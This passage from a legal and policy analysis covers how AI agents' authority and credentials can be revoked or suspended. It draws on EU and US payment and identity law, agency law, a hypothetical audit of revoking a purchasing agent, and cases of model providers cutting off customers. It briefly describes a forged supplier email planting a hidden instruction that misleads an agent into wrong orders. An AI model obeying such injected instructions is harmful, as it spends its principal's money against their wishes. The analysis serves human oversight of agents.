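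The EU's digital identity wallet holds a person's or company's identity data and other official attestations, and can create signatures. Article 5a(9) requires member states to ensure that a wallet can be revoked at the user's explicit request, when its security has been compromised, and when the user dies or the company closes. The user doesn't have to give a reason. Article 5a(13) makes revocation free for individuals but doesn't rule out charging companies. Article 5a sets no deadline for acting on a user's request.

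Article 5e has separate rules for a security breach that makes wallets unreliable. The member state that provided the wallets must suspend them without undue delay and inform users and the services that accept them. If the problem is fixed within three months, the state must restore the wallets; otherwise, it must withdraw and revoke them. A suspension therefore cannot last indefinitely, which would be a useful rule for agents too.

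Supervisory bodies mostly act against companies. Under Article 20(3), a supervisor can set a deadline for a trust service provider to fix a failure. If the provider misses it, the supervisor can withdraw its qualified status if the failure's extent, duration and consequences justify doing so. Under Article 46a(5), a supervisor can similarly order a wallet provider to suspend or stop its service. Under Article 46a(4)(f), it can remove a business that uses wallets illegally or fraudulently from the register of businesses allowed to accept them. (Commentary from before the 2024 amendment cites Article 17 for the supervisor's role, which is now in Articles 46a and 46b.) Articles 46a and 46b list no power to revoke one person's certificate. The supervisor's powers suit cases where a provider keeps failing, but are too slow for dealing with a single compromised credential.

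### Payment cards

Payment law relies more on money than on deadlines. Under Article 69 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2, consolidated text, EUR-Lex 2025), a cardholder who discovers that a card is lost or stolen must tell the issuer without undue delay. Article 70 requires the issuer to accept this notice at all times and free of charge, and then to prevent all further use of the card. The issuer may charge only the direct cost of replacing the card. If the cardholder asks, the issuer must also provide a way to prove, for 18 months after the notice, that the cardholder gave it.

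Under Article 74, the cardholder may have to bear up to €50 of the losses from unauthorised payments made before the notice, or nothing if they couldn't have detected the theft before the payment. The cap doesn't apply if the cardholder acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, as the EBA, the EU's banking authority, has confirmed. The cardholder pays nothing for unauthorised payments made after the notice, or if the issuer failed to provide a way to give notice, unless they acted fraudulently. Article 73 requires the issuer to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the national authority in writing.

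In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets the limits according to how quickly the consumer reports the loss:

- Within two business days of learning of it, the consumer owes at most $50.
- After two business days, the limit rises to $500. The bank can count the later transfers only if it shows that prompt notice would have prevented them.
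- If an unauthorised transfer appears on a statement and the consumer doesn't report it within 60 days, there is no cap on further transfers that a report would have prevented.

In an example from Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a thief steals a debit card on Monday, the owner finds out on Wednesday, the thief takes $100 on Thursday, and the owner tells the bank on Friday. The bank can charge the owner no more than $50. If the owner had waited until the following Wednesday to tell the bank, and the thief had taken another $600 the day before, the owner could have owed $500.

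Under official commentary from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, a consumer's liability depends only on how promptly they report to the bank. A careless cardholder therefore has more protection in the United States than in the EU. Notice counts once the consumer has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if no employee receives it, so a bank can't delay notice by leaving the phone unanswered.

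Both sets of rules encourage cardholders to report early and issuers to act on reports at once. If a bank takes an hour to block a card, it generally pays for whatever the thief spends in that hour. The bank can weigh that loss against the cost of a faster system, so no regulator has to decide how many minutes are reasonable. A certificate authority has no such direct incentive. A runtime provider would have the same incentive as the bank if it had to pay for orders an agent placed after the firm reported a problem, and some proposals for agent liability would move in that direction.

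The drawback is that the issuer saves money by blocking too readily, while the customer is left with a card that doesn't work. Article 68 of PSD2 partly corrects for this. An issuer may block a card on its own initiative only if the contract allows it and there is an objective reason, such as suspected fraud. It must tell the cardholder the reason, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless security or another law prevents it. Once the reason no longer applies, it must unblock the card or replace it.

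Article 68 also covers companies that customers authorise to start payments from their bank accounts, which is close to what an agent does. A bank may deny such a company access to an account only for justified and documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. It must tell the customer and immediately report the incident to the competent authority, which assesses the case. The bank can still block access before that assessment, but it cannot exclude a competitor without disclosing it.

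These protections are weaker than they look for the firm with the purchasing agent. Regulation E protects only consumers, and PSD2 lets a payment provider and a business customer agree that the liability limits in Article 74 won't apply. Blocking a card generally doesn't recall payments either, because Article 80 normally prevents a payer from revoking an order once the payment provider has received it.

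A bigger difficulty is that the limits cover unauthorised payments, and the firm did authorise its agent to pay. Under the CFPB's commentary, a consumer who gives another person authority to pay is liable even for payments that exceed the permission, until the consumer tells the bank that the authority has ended. It isn't settled whether the same rule would apply to software. If it did, the firm would remain liable after complaining to the runtime provider, until someone notified the bank.

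EU lawmakers have agreed on a regulation to replace much of PSD2. Clifford Chance expects most of the new rules to apply from the first half of 2028 (*Impact of PSD3*, 2026).

### Card tokens for AI agents

Card networks now issue payment tokens specifically for agents. Mastercard calls its credentials "Agentic tokens". GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the foundation that oversees a global system of company identifiers, reports that Visa's and Mastercard's services have processed agents' payments in production since December 2025.

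These services build on the tokens that phone wallets use in place of a card number. The bank that issued the card can have the network suspend or delete one token while the card keeps working. The company that requested the token, such as the wallet provider, can also do this, and the cardholder can ask either of them to. If agent tokens work the same way, the firm could cancel its agent's token through its bank or the company that runs the agent. The bank, that company and the network could also act without the firm. The marketplace could only refuse the token.

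Replacing a firm's payment card may not stop its AI agent from overspending. When a bank issues a new card, the card network can attach the existing tokens to it so that subscriptions and phone payments continue. The agent's token could carry over in the same way, so the firm should explicitly tell the bank to cancel it.

GLEIF expects those responsible for agents to issue and revoke credentials frequently, perhaps even "on the fly", and warns that this could be hard in systems that need a third party at every step. GLEIF has an interest here, because it proposes its own company credential as a basis for agents' mandates, but the concern is still reasonable. A bank that handles a few lost cards per customer in a decade may need a different process for agents that start and stop several times a day.

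### Apple and Facebook, January 2019

Apple lets companies install their own iPhone apps on employees' phones without going through the App Store. Each company signs these apps with an enterprise certificate from Apple, and the apps won't run if Apple has revoked the certificate. In January 2019 the news site TechCrunch reported that Facebook had used its certificate to distribute a "research" app to members of the public, including teenagers, whom it paid for extensive access to their phone activity. Apple's terms restricted the certificates to internal use, and Apple revoked Facebook's the day after the report.

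The research app and Facebook's internal apps stopped working on iPhones. Employees lost test versions of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, as well as apps for services such as shuttle buses and lunch menus. The public versions in the App Store were unaffected. Apple restored Facebook's ability to run internal apps about a day later.

Apple had written the terms, issued the certificate and made the phones that checked it, so it could act quickly and without anyone's agreement. Facebook could negotiate or sue, but there was no independent body to review the decision. Much of the damage occurred because one certificate covered so many apps. If each app had had its own certificate, Apple could have stopped the research app without disabling the lunch menus.

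The marketplace is in a similar position with the purchasing agent's delivery sub-agent, since it issued the sub-agent's token and decides whether to accept it. It can cut off the sub-agent immediately, and the firm's deliveries would then stop being tracked and rerouted, even if the marketplace was wrong to do so.

### The systems compared

| System | Who may trigger revocation or a block | Who carries it out | How fast | Who bears losses meanwhile | How to undo a mistake |
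|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected vehicles (US design) | Other cars report; the misbehaviour authority decides | Misbehaviour authority with four other organisations | No deadline; depends on the next list reaching other cars | No rule | Wipe the device and enrol it again |
| EU signature certificates | Article 24(3) doesn't specify | Trust service provider | Within 24 hours of the request | Provider if at fault; otherwise national law decides | New certificate; a suspension can end where national law allows one |
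| EU identity wallets | User; member state after a breach | Member state or wallet provider | No deadline in Article 5a for a user's request; "without undue delay" after a breach | No specific rule for the waiting period | New wallet after revocation; restoration after a suspension |
| Payment cards (EU) | Cardholder; issuer for objective reasons | Issuer | On notice | Cardholder up to €50 before notice, with exceptions; issuer afterwards | Issuer unblocks or replaces the card |
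| Debit cards (US) | Consumer | Bank | No deadline in the liability rule | Consumer up to $50 or $500 before notice, more after 60 days; bank afterwards | Bank's own procedures |
| Apple enterprise certificates | Apple | Apple | One day after the press report in 2019 | The company that holds the certificate | Apple restores access |

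## Giving the principal a right to revoke that is as easy to use as delegation

When a cardholder reports a lost card, the bank must prevent any further use of it. Agency law, the rules on people who act for others, gives the firm with the purchasing agent a comparable right, since a principal can end an agent's authority at almost any time. But those rules don't require revoking to be easy. Revoking a software agent's authority can take far longer than delegating it did, and a principal who finds it too much trouble may leave a misbehaving agent running.

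### The right to end an agent's authority

In the US, the usual statement of a principal's right to revoke is section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Its restatements summarise judge-made law, and courts often follow them, but they aren't statutes.

An agent has actual authority while it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act. The principal can revoke that authority by telling the agent, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice. The principal can do this "notwithstanding any agreement" between the two. If the firm hires a human buyer for a year and promises not to withdraw the buyer's authority, the firm can still withdraw it in March. It may owe the buyer damages for breaking the contract, but the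 buyer has no right to keep ordering parts.

The main exception is a power given as security. Suppose a lender finances the firm's stock of parts and receives a power to sell them if the firm stops repaying. Unless they agreed otherwise, the firm can't revoke that power, which normally lasts until the firm repays the loan or the lender gives up the power. Proxies to vote shares are another exception where legislation allows them to be irrevocable.

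A runtime provider could not easily claim the security exception by writing "irrevocable" into its terms. Under section 3.12, the power must protect title to property or secure a duty other than those that come with the agency relationship. The firm's duty to pay a monthly fee for the agent would probably not count. If an agent holds a security power, it should use a separate credential for it, so that the firm can revoke the agent's other credentials without affecting the lender's rights.

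Authority can also end without a revocation. It generally ends when the principal is a company that starts winding up, or when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal no longer wants it to act. A human buyer who hears that the firm has dropped a product line will stop ordering parts for it. A program may keep ordering them, and its tokens will still work. A principal who delegates to software therefore can't count on the agent's good sense to make up for a slow revocation.

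### Third parties who haven't heard

Even after a valid revocation, the firm may have to honour new orders if something it said or did leads a supplier to reasonably believe that the agent still has authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and under section 3.11 it lasts until the belief stops being reasonable.

*Law at the Speed of AI* cites an English case from 1879, *Drew v Nunn*, in which a man's insanity ended his wife's authority to buy goods on his credit. But he had earlier presented her as authorised, so a trader who didn't know her authority had ended could still make him pay.

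US states word this protection differently. The California Code, as it stood in 2010, made a good-faith deal binding on the principal if the other side had no "actual knowledge" of the revocation. Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances That Terminate Agency Not Coupled With Interest* (2023) provides that revocation ends the agency for every person who has "notice" of it. The difference could matter when software does the checking, for example if the firm's revocation appears on a public list that a supplier's ordering system never consults. The supplier has no actual knowledge, so the firm would probably have to pay under the California wording. In Montana, the firm could argue that the list gave the supplier notice. Under section 3.11, it could argue that skipping a check that takes a fraction of a second is unreasonable.

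*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a contract in which the parties agree that a revocation sent through a shared system counts as notice from the moment the system records it. A supplier that accepted an agent's credential after the credential had failed the check would then struggle to argue that its reliance was reasonable. The paper concedes that binding people outside the contract would take legislation.

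Without such a contract, the firm should tell its suppliers as well as its runtime provider. Under section 2.05, a firm can be liable if it knows that others wrongly believe an agent is acting for it, and that they may lose money as a result, but doesn't take reasonable steps to correct them.

### How far the rules fit software

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents in law. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". But the comment includes the qualifier "at present", and Kolt points out that its drafters cited only one article in support and none of the earlier scholarship against it. Some scholars would apply agency law whenever a computer does a human agent's job, while others think this would only add confusion.

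Kolt describes a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law grows as programs become more autonomous. He also quotes law professor Simon Chesterman's objection that agency law would help least with the most independent systems. A principal isn't liable for what an agent does outside its actual or apparent authority, so responsibility would be left with the software. *AI Agents are not ready* raises the further difficulty that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does.

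These disagreements matter more for liability than for revocation. If the program is only a tool, the firm needs no right under agency law to stop using it. The firm does need the cooperation of the runtime provider, which is a company and can receive notice. When an employee clicks "disconnect", the provider receives notice at a recorded time, and any deadline for acting can run from then.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, propose using agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, rather than applying it directly to software. They also argue that the design of online services can restrain an AI agent more firmly than the law restrains a person.

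A dismissed human buyer can still phone in an order to a supplier who hasn't heard about the dismissal, and the firm may be bound by it because the buyer appeared to have authority. A marketplace will refuse an order from an AI agent whose token has been revoked, so the question of apparent authority doesn't arise. This only works if the agent has its own token and the marketplace checks it. If the agent logs in with the firm's own password, the marketplace can't tell that the firm has revoked the agent's authority.

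### Employees and shared agents

The firm is the principal, even though an employee clicked through the consent screen. Under section 3.15, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. By analogy, the firm should decide which employees may connect AI agents to its accounts, and it should keep a list of those who have.

The right to revoke should belong to the firm too, not just to the employee who set up the agent. Otherwise, nobody can stop the agent while that employee is on holiday, and an employee who has left on bad terms can still stop the firm's purchasing. The firm should therefore name several people who can revoke, and remove their access when they leave.

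Ordinary access records often don't show who those people are. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues give an example in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body that develops identity standards. Alice owns a file and has shared it with Bob, who asks her to share it with Carol too. The log shows that Alice gave Carol access, but not that Bob asked for it. If Bob later asks Alice to remove Carol, Alice has to rely on memory to know whether he has any say in the matter. The firm's Google administrator would be in the same position if a sales manager asked them to disconnect the purchasing agent.

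Two people can also be principals of the same agent, for example a couple whose agent books travel from a joint account. Section 3.16 allows this but has no rule on whether one of them can revoke alone. Each person should be able to withdraw the agent's access to their own mailbox or bank account. For the joint account, it makes sense to let either of them stop the agent but require both to restart it, because the agent was supposed to act with both people's agreement. If stopping it also required both, the agent could go on spending one person's money because the other hadn't answered a message.

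### Why revoking should be at least as easy as delegating

No single text established the idea that revoking an AI agent's authority should be as easy as delegating it. DataRobot, a company that sells AI agent software, puts it most directly in a blog post: "Revocation is as easy as creation." The company contrasts this with a system where creating an agent takes one controlled step but removing it takes "a ticket and a week".

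Bucci and colleagues make a related but weaker demand. Their draft requires that a delegated permission be revocable, except while a network failure prevents it, but doesn't set a standard for how easy revocation must be. The requirement comes from Marc Stiegler's list of seven things people can do when they share in the physical world and should be able to do online. People can share without undue delay, share only part of what they have, let the recipient share it further, combine permissions from several sources, take a permission back, hold someone responsible for its use, and do all this across organisations that don't trust each other.

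For revoking to be as easy as delegating, the principal must be able to revoke each delegation separately. Bucci and colleagues imagine a nightclub that gives each member a secret code. A member who tells a friend the code can't withdraw the friend's access without changing the code, and the club can't tell which of the two came in. They call sharing a code this way impersonation rather than delegation, and the purchasing agent's shared marketplace password is an example.

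The case for equal ease can be built up in steps:

1. The firm can't know in advance everything the agent will do, so it can correct a bad decision to delegate only by revoking later.
2. A delay in delegating usually costs convenience. If approval takes until tomorrow, an employee can order today's parts by hand.
3. A delay in revoking can allow further harm. An agent that places a wrong order every ten minutes can place about 1,000 in the week that a slow ticket takes, unless it reaches its payment limit first.
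4. Mistakes in the two directions are not equally easy to repair. The firm can usually delegate again after an unnecessary revocation, but it may be unable to return 400 custom brackets.
5. If the designers of a system have to put extra steps somewhere, they should therefore put them on delegating.

Steps 2 and 4 have exceptions. An agent that takes over deliveries during a transport strike may be needed within the hour, and stopping an agent halfway through a job can do damage that granting permission again will not undo.

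Step 5 also needs a limit, because too many obstacles to delegating can make revocation harder. Bucci and colleagues describe a user who at first considers each of an agent's requests for permission, then starts clicking "OK" without reading, and finally grants broad permissions to stop the requests. They also warn that people who aren't allowed to pass on a permission will share their passwords instead. When an employee does that, the firm can't revoke the shared access separately from the employee's own. The extra steps should apply to grants that could do serious harm, such as permission to spend money or to act for months, and not to every request to read a document.

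Equal ease is also too low a standard on its own. If a firm requires a two-week security review before anyone connects an agent, equal ease would permit a two-week wait to disconnect it. A company could also meet the standard by making delegation more tedious. There should be a fixed limit on how long revoking takes the principal, perhaps a minute.

The argument rests mostly on reasoning about the harm that delay can cause. Neither DataRobot's post nor the foundation's draft measures whether easier revocation reduces losses, and DataRobot has products to sell. The reasoning is strong for an agent that can spend money, because the loss grows with every order. It is weaker for an agent that only summarises public news, where revoking late may do no harm.

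### Privacy and consumer laws with the same idea

Article 7(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already sets a similar requirement for personal data. People who consent to a company's use of their data can withdraw that consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful, much as revoking an agent's credentials doesn't cancel orders the agent has already placed.

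The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, says withdrawing consent must be as easy in practice as giving it, though the two actions needn't be identical. In its example of a breach, a music festival collects consent with a click when it sells tickets online but accepts withdrawals only through a call centre during office hours. The festival breaks the rule even though the call is free.

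Since 19 June 2026, EU law has also required traders that sell to consumers through a website or app to offer an online withdrawal function when the consumer has a right to withdraw from the contract. That right usually lasts 14 days, and the function must stay available and easy to find for that whole period. The consumer identifies the contract and then presses a button to confirm. The trader must promptly send an acknowledgement with the date and time of the request.

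In October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click to cancel" rule. It would have required sellers of subscriptions to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up, and to let customers cancel through the same medium they had used to sign up. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in July 2025, days before companies had to comply with this requirement, because the FTC had not done a preliminary economic analysis that the law requires for rules with large costs. The court did not reject the idea that cancelling should be as easy as signing up.

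An older US statute still requires online sellers to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. The FTC relied on it in a case against Amazon, where it alleged that customers could join Amazon Prime with one or two clicks, but that cancelling took four pages, six clicks and a choice among fifteen options. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing.

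The GDPR protects individuals, and the other rules protect mainly consumers, so a firm of 40 people would have to get similar terms from its suppliers by contract. These laws also deal with one company at a time, as when a consumer cancels a subscription, but the firm has to withdraw its agent's authority at several companies.

### Five measures of ease

To decide whether revoking an agent is "as easy" as delegating to it, someone can test both with a stopwatch and record five things:

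- **Steps:** the number of clicks, typed entries, messages and calls the principal has to make. Revoking should take no more than delegating did.
- **Time:** how long those steps take, from the moment the principal starts until the last service has received the request. Tokens may take longer to stop working, but that is a technical delay the principal can't shorten.
- **Login:** whether the principal has to prove their identity again, or more thoroughly than when delegating.
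- **Reach:** how many of the agent's credentials the principal's action ends. It should end all those the agent obtained as a result of the delegation.
- **Confirmation:** what the principal receives as proof. An acknowledgement of the request is useful, but the principal also needs to know which credentials have stopped working and which have not.

A service can do well on the first three and still leave the principal exposed. One-click revocation is of little use if it ends the agent's access to the mailbox but lets it keep placing orders.

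### An audit of the purchasing agent

The following audit is hypothetical, and its times are illustrative. The firm had already saved its marketplace login, payment token and model key with the runtime provider. To delegate, an employee who was logged in to Google chose an account on the consent screen, ticked the permissions and pressed "Allow". This took 25 seconds and three actions on one screen, and the agent then started work with all its credentials.

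Months later, the employee suspects that a forged email has misled the agent and tries to revoke its authority. This means visiting four services:

| Service | What the employee does | Actions | Time | New login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Opens the list of connected apps, selects the runtime provider, removes it | 3 | 20 seconds | No |
| Marketplace | Logs in, enters a code from a phone, changes the password, signs out all other sessions | 4 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | Yes |
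| Payment provider | Logs in, enters a code from a phone, finds the token, cancels it | 4 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | Yes |
| Model provider | Logs in, finds the key, deletes it | 3 | 2 minutes | Yes |
| **Total** | | **14** | **9 minutes** | **3 of 4** |

Revoking takes nearly five times as many actions as delegating and almost 22 times as long. The audit also assumes that the employee knows which four services to visit.

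| Measure | Delegating | Revoking at Google alone | Revoking at all four services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3 actions | 3 actions: passes | 14 actions: fails |
| Time | 25 seconds | 20 seconds: passes | 9 minutes: fails |
| Login | No new login | No new login: passes | Three new logins: fails |
| Reach | All nine types of credential | Two of nine: fails | Five of nine: fails |
| Confirmation | Runtime provider shows the agent as active | App disappears from the list: passes for the mailbox | No service confirms that the agent has stopped: fails |

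Google passes four of the five measures, so a regulator who looked at each service separately might find little wrong with it. But the employee has to repeat the revocation at other services, and doing so still doesn't remove all of the agent's access.

At one order every ten minutes, the agent would place about one more order in those nine minutes, and the employee could reduce that risk by going to the marketplace first. The delivery sub-agent is a bigger problem because its 30-day token may survive the password change. The employee could finish all 14 actions, believe that everything had stopped, and find a week later that the sub-agent was still rerouting the firm's deliveries.

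A single stop control at the runtime provider would fix most of these failures. When the employee pressed it, the runtime provider would void the credentials it had issued, ask Google to void the refresh token, and stop giving the agent the saved password, payment token and model key. The agent could then no longer use eight of the nine types of credential, although anyone with a copy of the saved secrets could still use them until the firm changed them.

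For the ninth, the marketplace would have to void the delivery sub-agent's token at the firm's request. It should also give the firm's agent its own login, separate from the staff's. The companies would need a common set of commands for this, and DataRobot recommends OpenID Provider Commands, which defines operations such as suspend, revoke and delete.

The runtime provider could then send the employee a receipt listing each credential, the company responsible for it and when the credential stopped working. Until the marketplace replied, the receipt would show the delivery token as "not confirmed". The firm should still keep its ability to revoke access directly with Google, the marketplace and the other services, in case it needs to cut off an agent when the runtime provider is hacked, bankrupt or in dispute with the firm.

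### Misuse, reliance and unfinished work

Easy revocation also makes it easier to stop an agent for bad reasons. A thief who takes over an employee's account could stop the agent, and a competitor might want it stopped on the morning of an auction. But someone who controls that account can probably also delegate, and could do more harm with a new agent than by stopping the old one. The firm can limit the damage by alerting several people whenever anyone stops an agent, so that one of them can quickly reverse a wrongful stop.

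Requiring a stronger login to revoke would stop some attackers but also lock out their victims. An employee whose phone has been stolen can't enter a code from it, and a thief who is using the agent to spend the firm's money wants revocation to be difficult. Banks face the same problem with lost cards, and they block a card without asking the caller to produce it. The firm could keep a second way to revoke, such as a stop code that two managers store on paper.

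The law already protects much of suppliers' reliance on the agent, so they have less reason to object to easy revocation. Orders already accepted still stand, and apparent authority can protect a supplier who hasn't heard about the revocation. If the firm promised a supplier 12 monthly orders and stops after five, the supplier can claim compensation for the broken contract even if the agent has stopped acting.

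*Law at the Speed of AI* would sometimes give counterparties time before a revocation takes effect, by letting the parties agree on periods for notice or for fixing a problem. This delay is reasonable when a firm wants to change suppliers, but it would be dangerous when the firm thinks someone has hijacked its agent, because the agent could keep placing orders throughout the notice period.

The paper also suggests agreeing on compensation in advance, which works better in an emergency. If the contract sets the price of a sudden stop at €2,000, the firm can stop the agent at once and pay. Compensation works less well if the firm is insolvent or the supplier's loss is hard to value. A lender or supplier who can't accept that risk can ask for a power given as security, which the law already protects from revocation.

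Stopping an agent mid-task can also do harm. Kolt warns that termination may be impractical where it would cause significant economic losses. The purchasing agent might lose access after cancelling an old supplier but before placing the replacement order, or while rerouting a refrigerated lorry.

*Law at the Speed of AI* recommends narrowing an agent's authority in such cases instead of ending it. The firm could bar the agent from placing new orders but let it track the lorry. To do this, the firm needs what Bucci and colleagues demand for people generally, the ability to share only part of what they have. It can't narrow the agent's authority if it has given the agent one password for everything.

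The stop control should also show what the agent was doing, such as "two unpaid orders, one delivery being rerouted", but only after it has stopped new spending. Warnings that the employee must read first would delay an urgent stop, and a runtime provider that earns money from active agents has a reason to make them long.

### Easy to suspend, harder to restore

Many of these objections lose force if the easy control suspends the agent instead of permanently revoking its authority. Someone who is only suspicious can then act before knowing what has happened. How suspicious they should be depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the agent is misbehaving, L the loss that a suspension would prevent if it is, and C the cost of suspending it needlessly. Suspending is worthwhile if

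p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (L + C).

Suppose checking the agent takes two hours, during which a misled agent would place 12 unwanted orders of €150 each, so L is €1,800. If staff can place the necessary orders by hand at an extra cost of €200, the threshold is 200 / 2,000, or 10%, and the employee should suspend the agent even if it is probably working properly. But if a needless stop would halt a production line and cost €16,200, the threshold rises to 90%, and the firm would do better to narrow the agent's authority while somebody checks.

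Restoring the agent should be harder than suspending it, because whoever restores it is in effect delegating again, and because a thief could otherwise easily turn it back on. The firm could require someone with the authority to delegate, preferably not the person who reported the problem, to log in again and approve each permission separately.

Stricter reinstatement also has a drawback. If a needless suspension lasts two days because the only person who can lift it is travelling, C goes up, and employees will hesitate to suspend the agent the next time they are suspicious. The firm should therefore be strict about who may restore the agent and what they have to check, but make sure someone qualified is always available. A suspension should also have a deadline for either reinstating the agent or revoking its credentials, as with the EU's identity wallets.

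## What runtime and model providers should be able to cut off

A stop control at the runtime provider would let the firm suspend most of its purchasing agent's access in one step. The runtime provider and the model provider can also stop the agent on their own initiative. Both need some of that power because the firm's staff may be asleep when the agent goes wrong. But model providers have cut off customers, or threatened to, over business disputes.

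### What each provider can reach

The runtime provider can end the agent's process, void the credentials it issued, clear the jobs queued on its own machines, and delete the mailbox tokens it stores. But Google will still accept a deleted refresh token from anyone who kept a copy. The runtime provider should therefore ask Google to void the token before deleting its own copy, because the request must include the token.

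The model provider can only stop answering the agent's calls. The agent's tokens from a bank or mail service stay valid, and the runtime provider may be able to switch the agent to another company's model. A model provider's refusal therefore reliably stops an agent only if the runtime provider cannot switch models or chooses not to.

When a model provider revokes a key, the number of agents that stop depends on whose key it is. If a firm uses its own key, revoking it affects only that firm. But many runtime providers serve all their customers through a single contract with the model provider. If the model provider ends that contract, every customer loses the model, including those whose agents did nothing wrong. A separate key or identifier for each customer would let the model provider block only one firm.

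A developer gives up even this power when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy. The developer can sue someone who breaks the licence, but only the person running the copy, or whoever supplies the computers, can switch it off. Credentials therefore matter more for controlling agents that use such models, because they can be revoked whichever model an agent runs on. Google, for example, can still void the agent's mailbox token.

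### The case for letting providers act first

Providers can see patterns that no single customer can. Suppose the same forged supplier email reaches 40 firms. Each firm sees one strange order, but a model provider that monitors its traffic could notice 40 agents receiving the same hidden instruction and block that instruction for all of them within minutes. A runtime provider can see what an agent is doing across several services, while the marketplace sees only its orders and Google sees only its mail.

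Providers can also act when nobody at the firm is available. If the agent starts placing wrong orders on a Friday evening, the staff may not notice until Monday morning. The firm would probably want the runtime provider to suspend the agent before investigating.

But the same power can also stop many agents that are working properly. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* warns that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that depend on it. It also raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should decide to shut down AI that is built into business software. Some of a provider's customers are also its competitors, so the provider could have a commercial motive to cut them off.

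### What the standard contracts allow

A 2025 version of Anthropic's commercial terms let the company suspend a customer if it reasonably believed that its services were at risk, that the customer was breaking its usage rules, or that the law prohibited it from supplying the customer. Anthropic promised to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer had fixed the problem. It accepted no liability for losses that a suspension caused. It could also end the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice.

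OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 listed similar grounds: a legal requirement, a security risk or other credible risk of harm, and repeated or serious violations of its policies. OpenAI promised to make reasonable efforts to warn the customer and give it a chance to fix the problem first. Both companies revise their terms, so a firm should check the version it has agreed to.

Neither suspension clause let the customer appeal to anyone outside the company, and neither covered agents in the middle of a task. If the model stops answering partway through an order, the runtime provider has to deal with the unfinished job. Contracts with runtime providers should therefore specify what happens when the model becomes unavailable. A sensible default is to suspend the agent, keep a list of its unfinished work and alert the firm.

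The runtime provider also needs to know why the model stopped. The firm may want to switch the agent to another model after an outage or the end of a contract, but switching would restart the harm if the model provider had blocked the agent for following a forged email. A model provider that refuses an agent for safety reasons should tell the runtime provider so, and the agent should then stay suspended at the runtime provider until the firm has checked it.

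### Anthropic and Windsurf, 2025

Windsurf makes a programming tool that lets developers choose among several companies' models. In June 2025 it told users that Anthropic was withdrawing, with less than a week's notice, nearly all of the capacity it sold Windsurf for Claude 3.x models. In its statement, now published as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity and that Anthropic's conduct would harm many others in the industry.

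Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gave a commercial reason for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), he confirmed that Anthropic did it mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." He also mentioned limited computing capacity. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) notes that nobody had confirmed the purchase and that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent.

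Windsurf removed direct access to the Claude 3.x models for free users, bought some capacity from other suppliers and offered a discount on Google's Gemini. Users could still reach Claude with their own Anthropic keys. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Cognition, another maker of coding agents, bought the company in July 2025, and all paying users got direct access to a newer Claude model that month.

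Kaplan's reason is ordinary for a company that doesn't want to supply a rival. It doesn't justify giving customers less than a week to adapt, because neither he nor Windsurf described any misuse that Anthropic had to stop quickly.

### Anthropic's subscription tokens, 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic stopped outside agent tools from running on Claude subscriptions. A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee and can log in to Anthropic's own programming agent, Claude Code, which then receives a token. Other tools had been using these tokens while presenting themselves as Claude Code. Anthropic said that its terms prohibited this, and that the unusual traffic made users' problems hard to diagnose. Users objected that the block came without warning. They could switch to an API key, but Anthropic charges for API use by volume, which can cost far more than a subscription for an agent that runs all day.

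Anthropic had issued the tokens and could have revoked them. Instead, it blocked their use in other tools but let them keep working in Claude Code. This was narrower than revocation, but an agent using one in another tool would still have stopped mid-job. A firm that runs an agent on a personal subscription takes this risk, however reliable the agent is.

### OpenAI and Cursor, 2026

Cursor is another programming tool that offers several companies' models. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shut-off date.

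OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It alleged that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the maximum notice the contract provided, 76 days, but withheld future models, including the more capable Astra.

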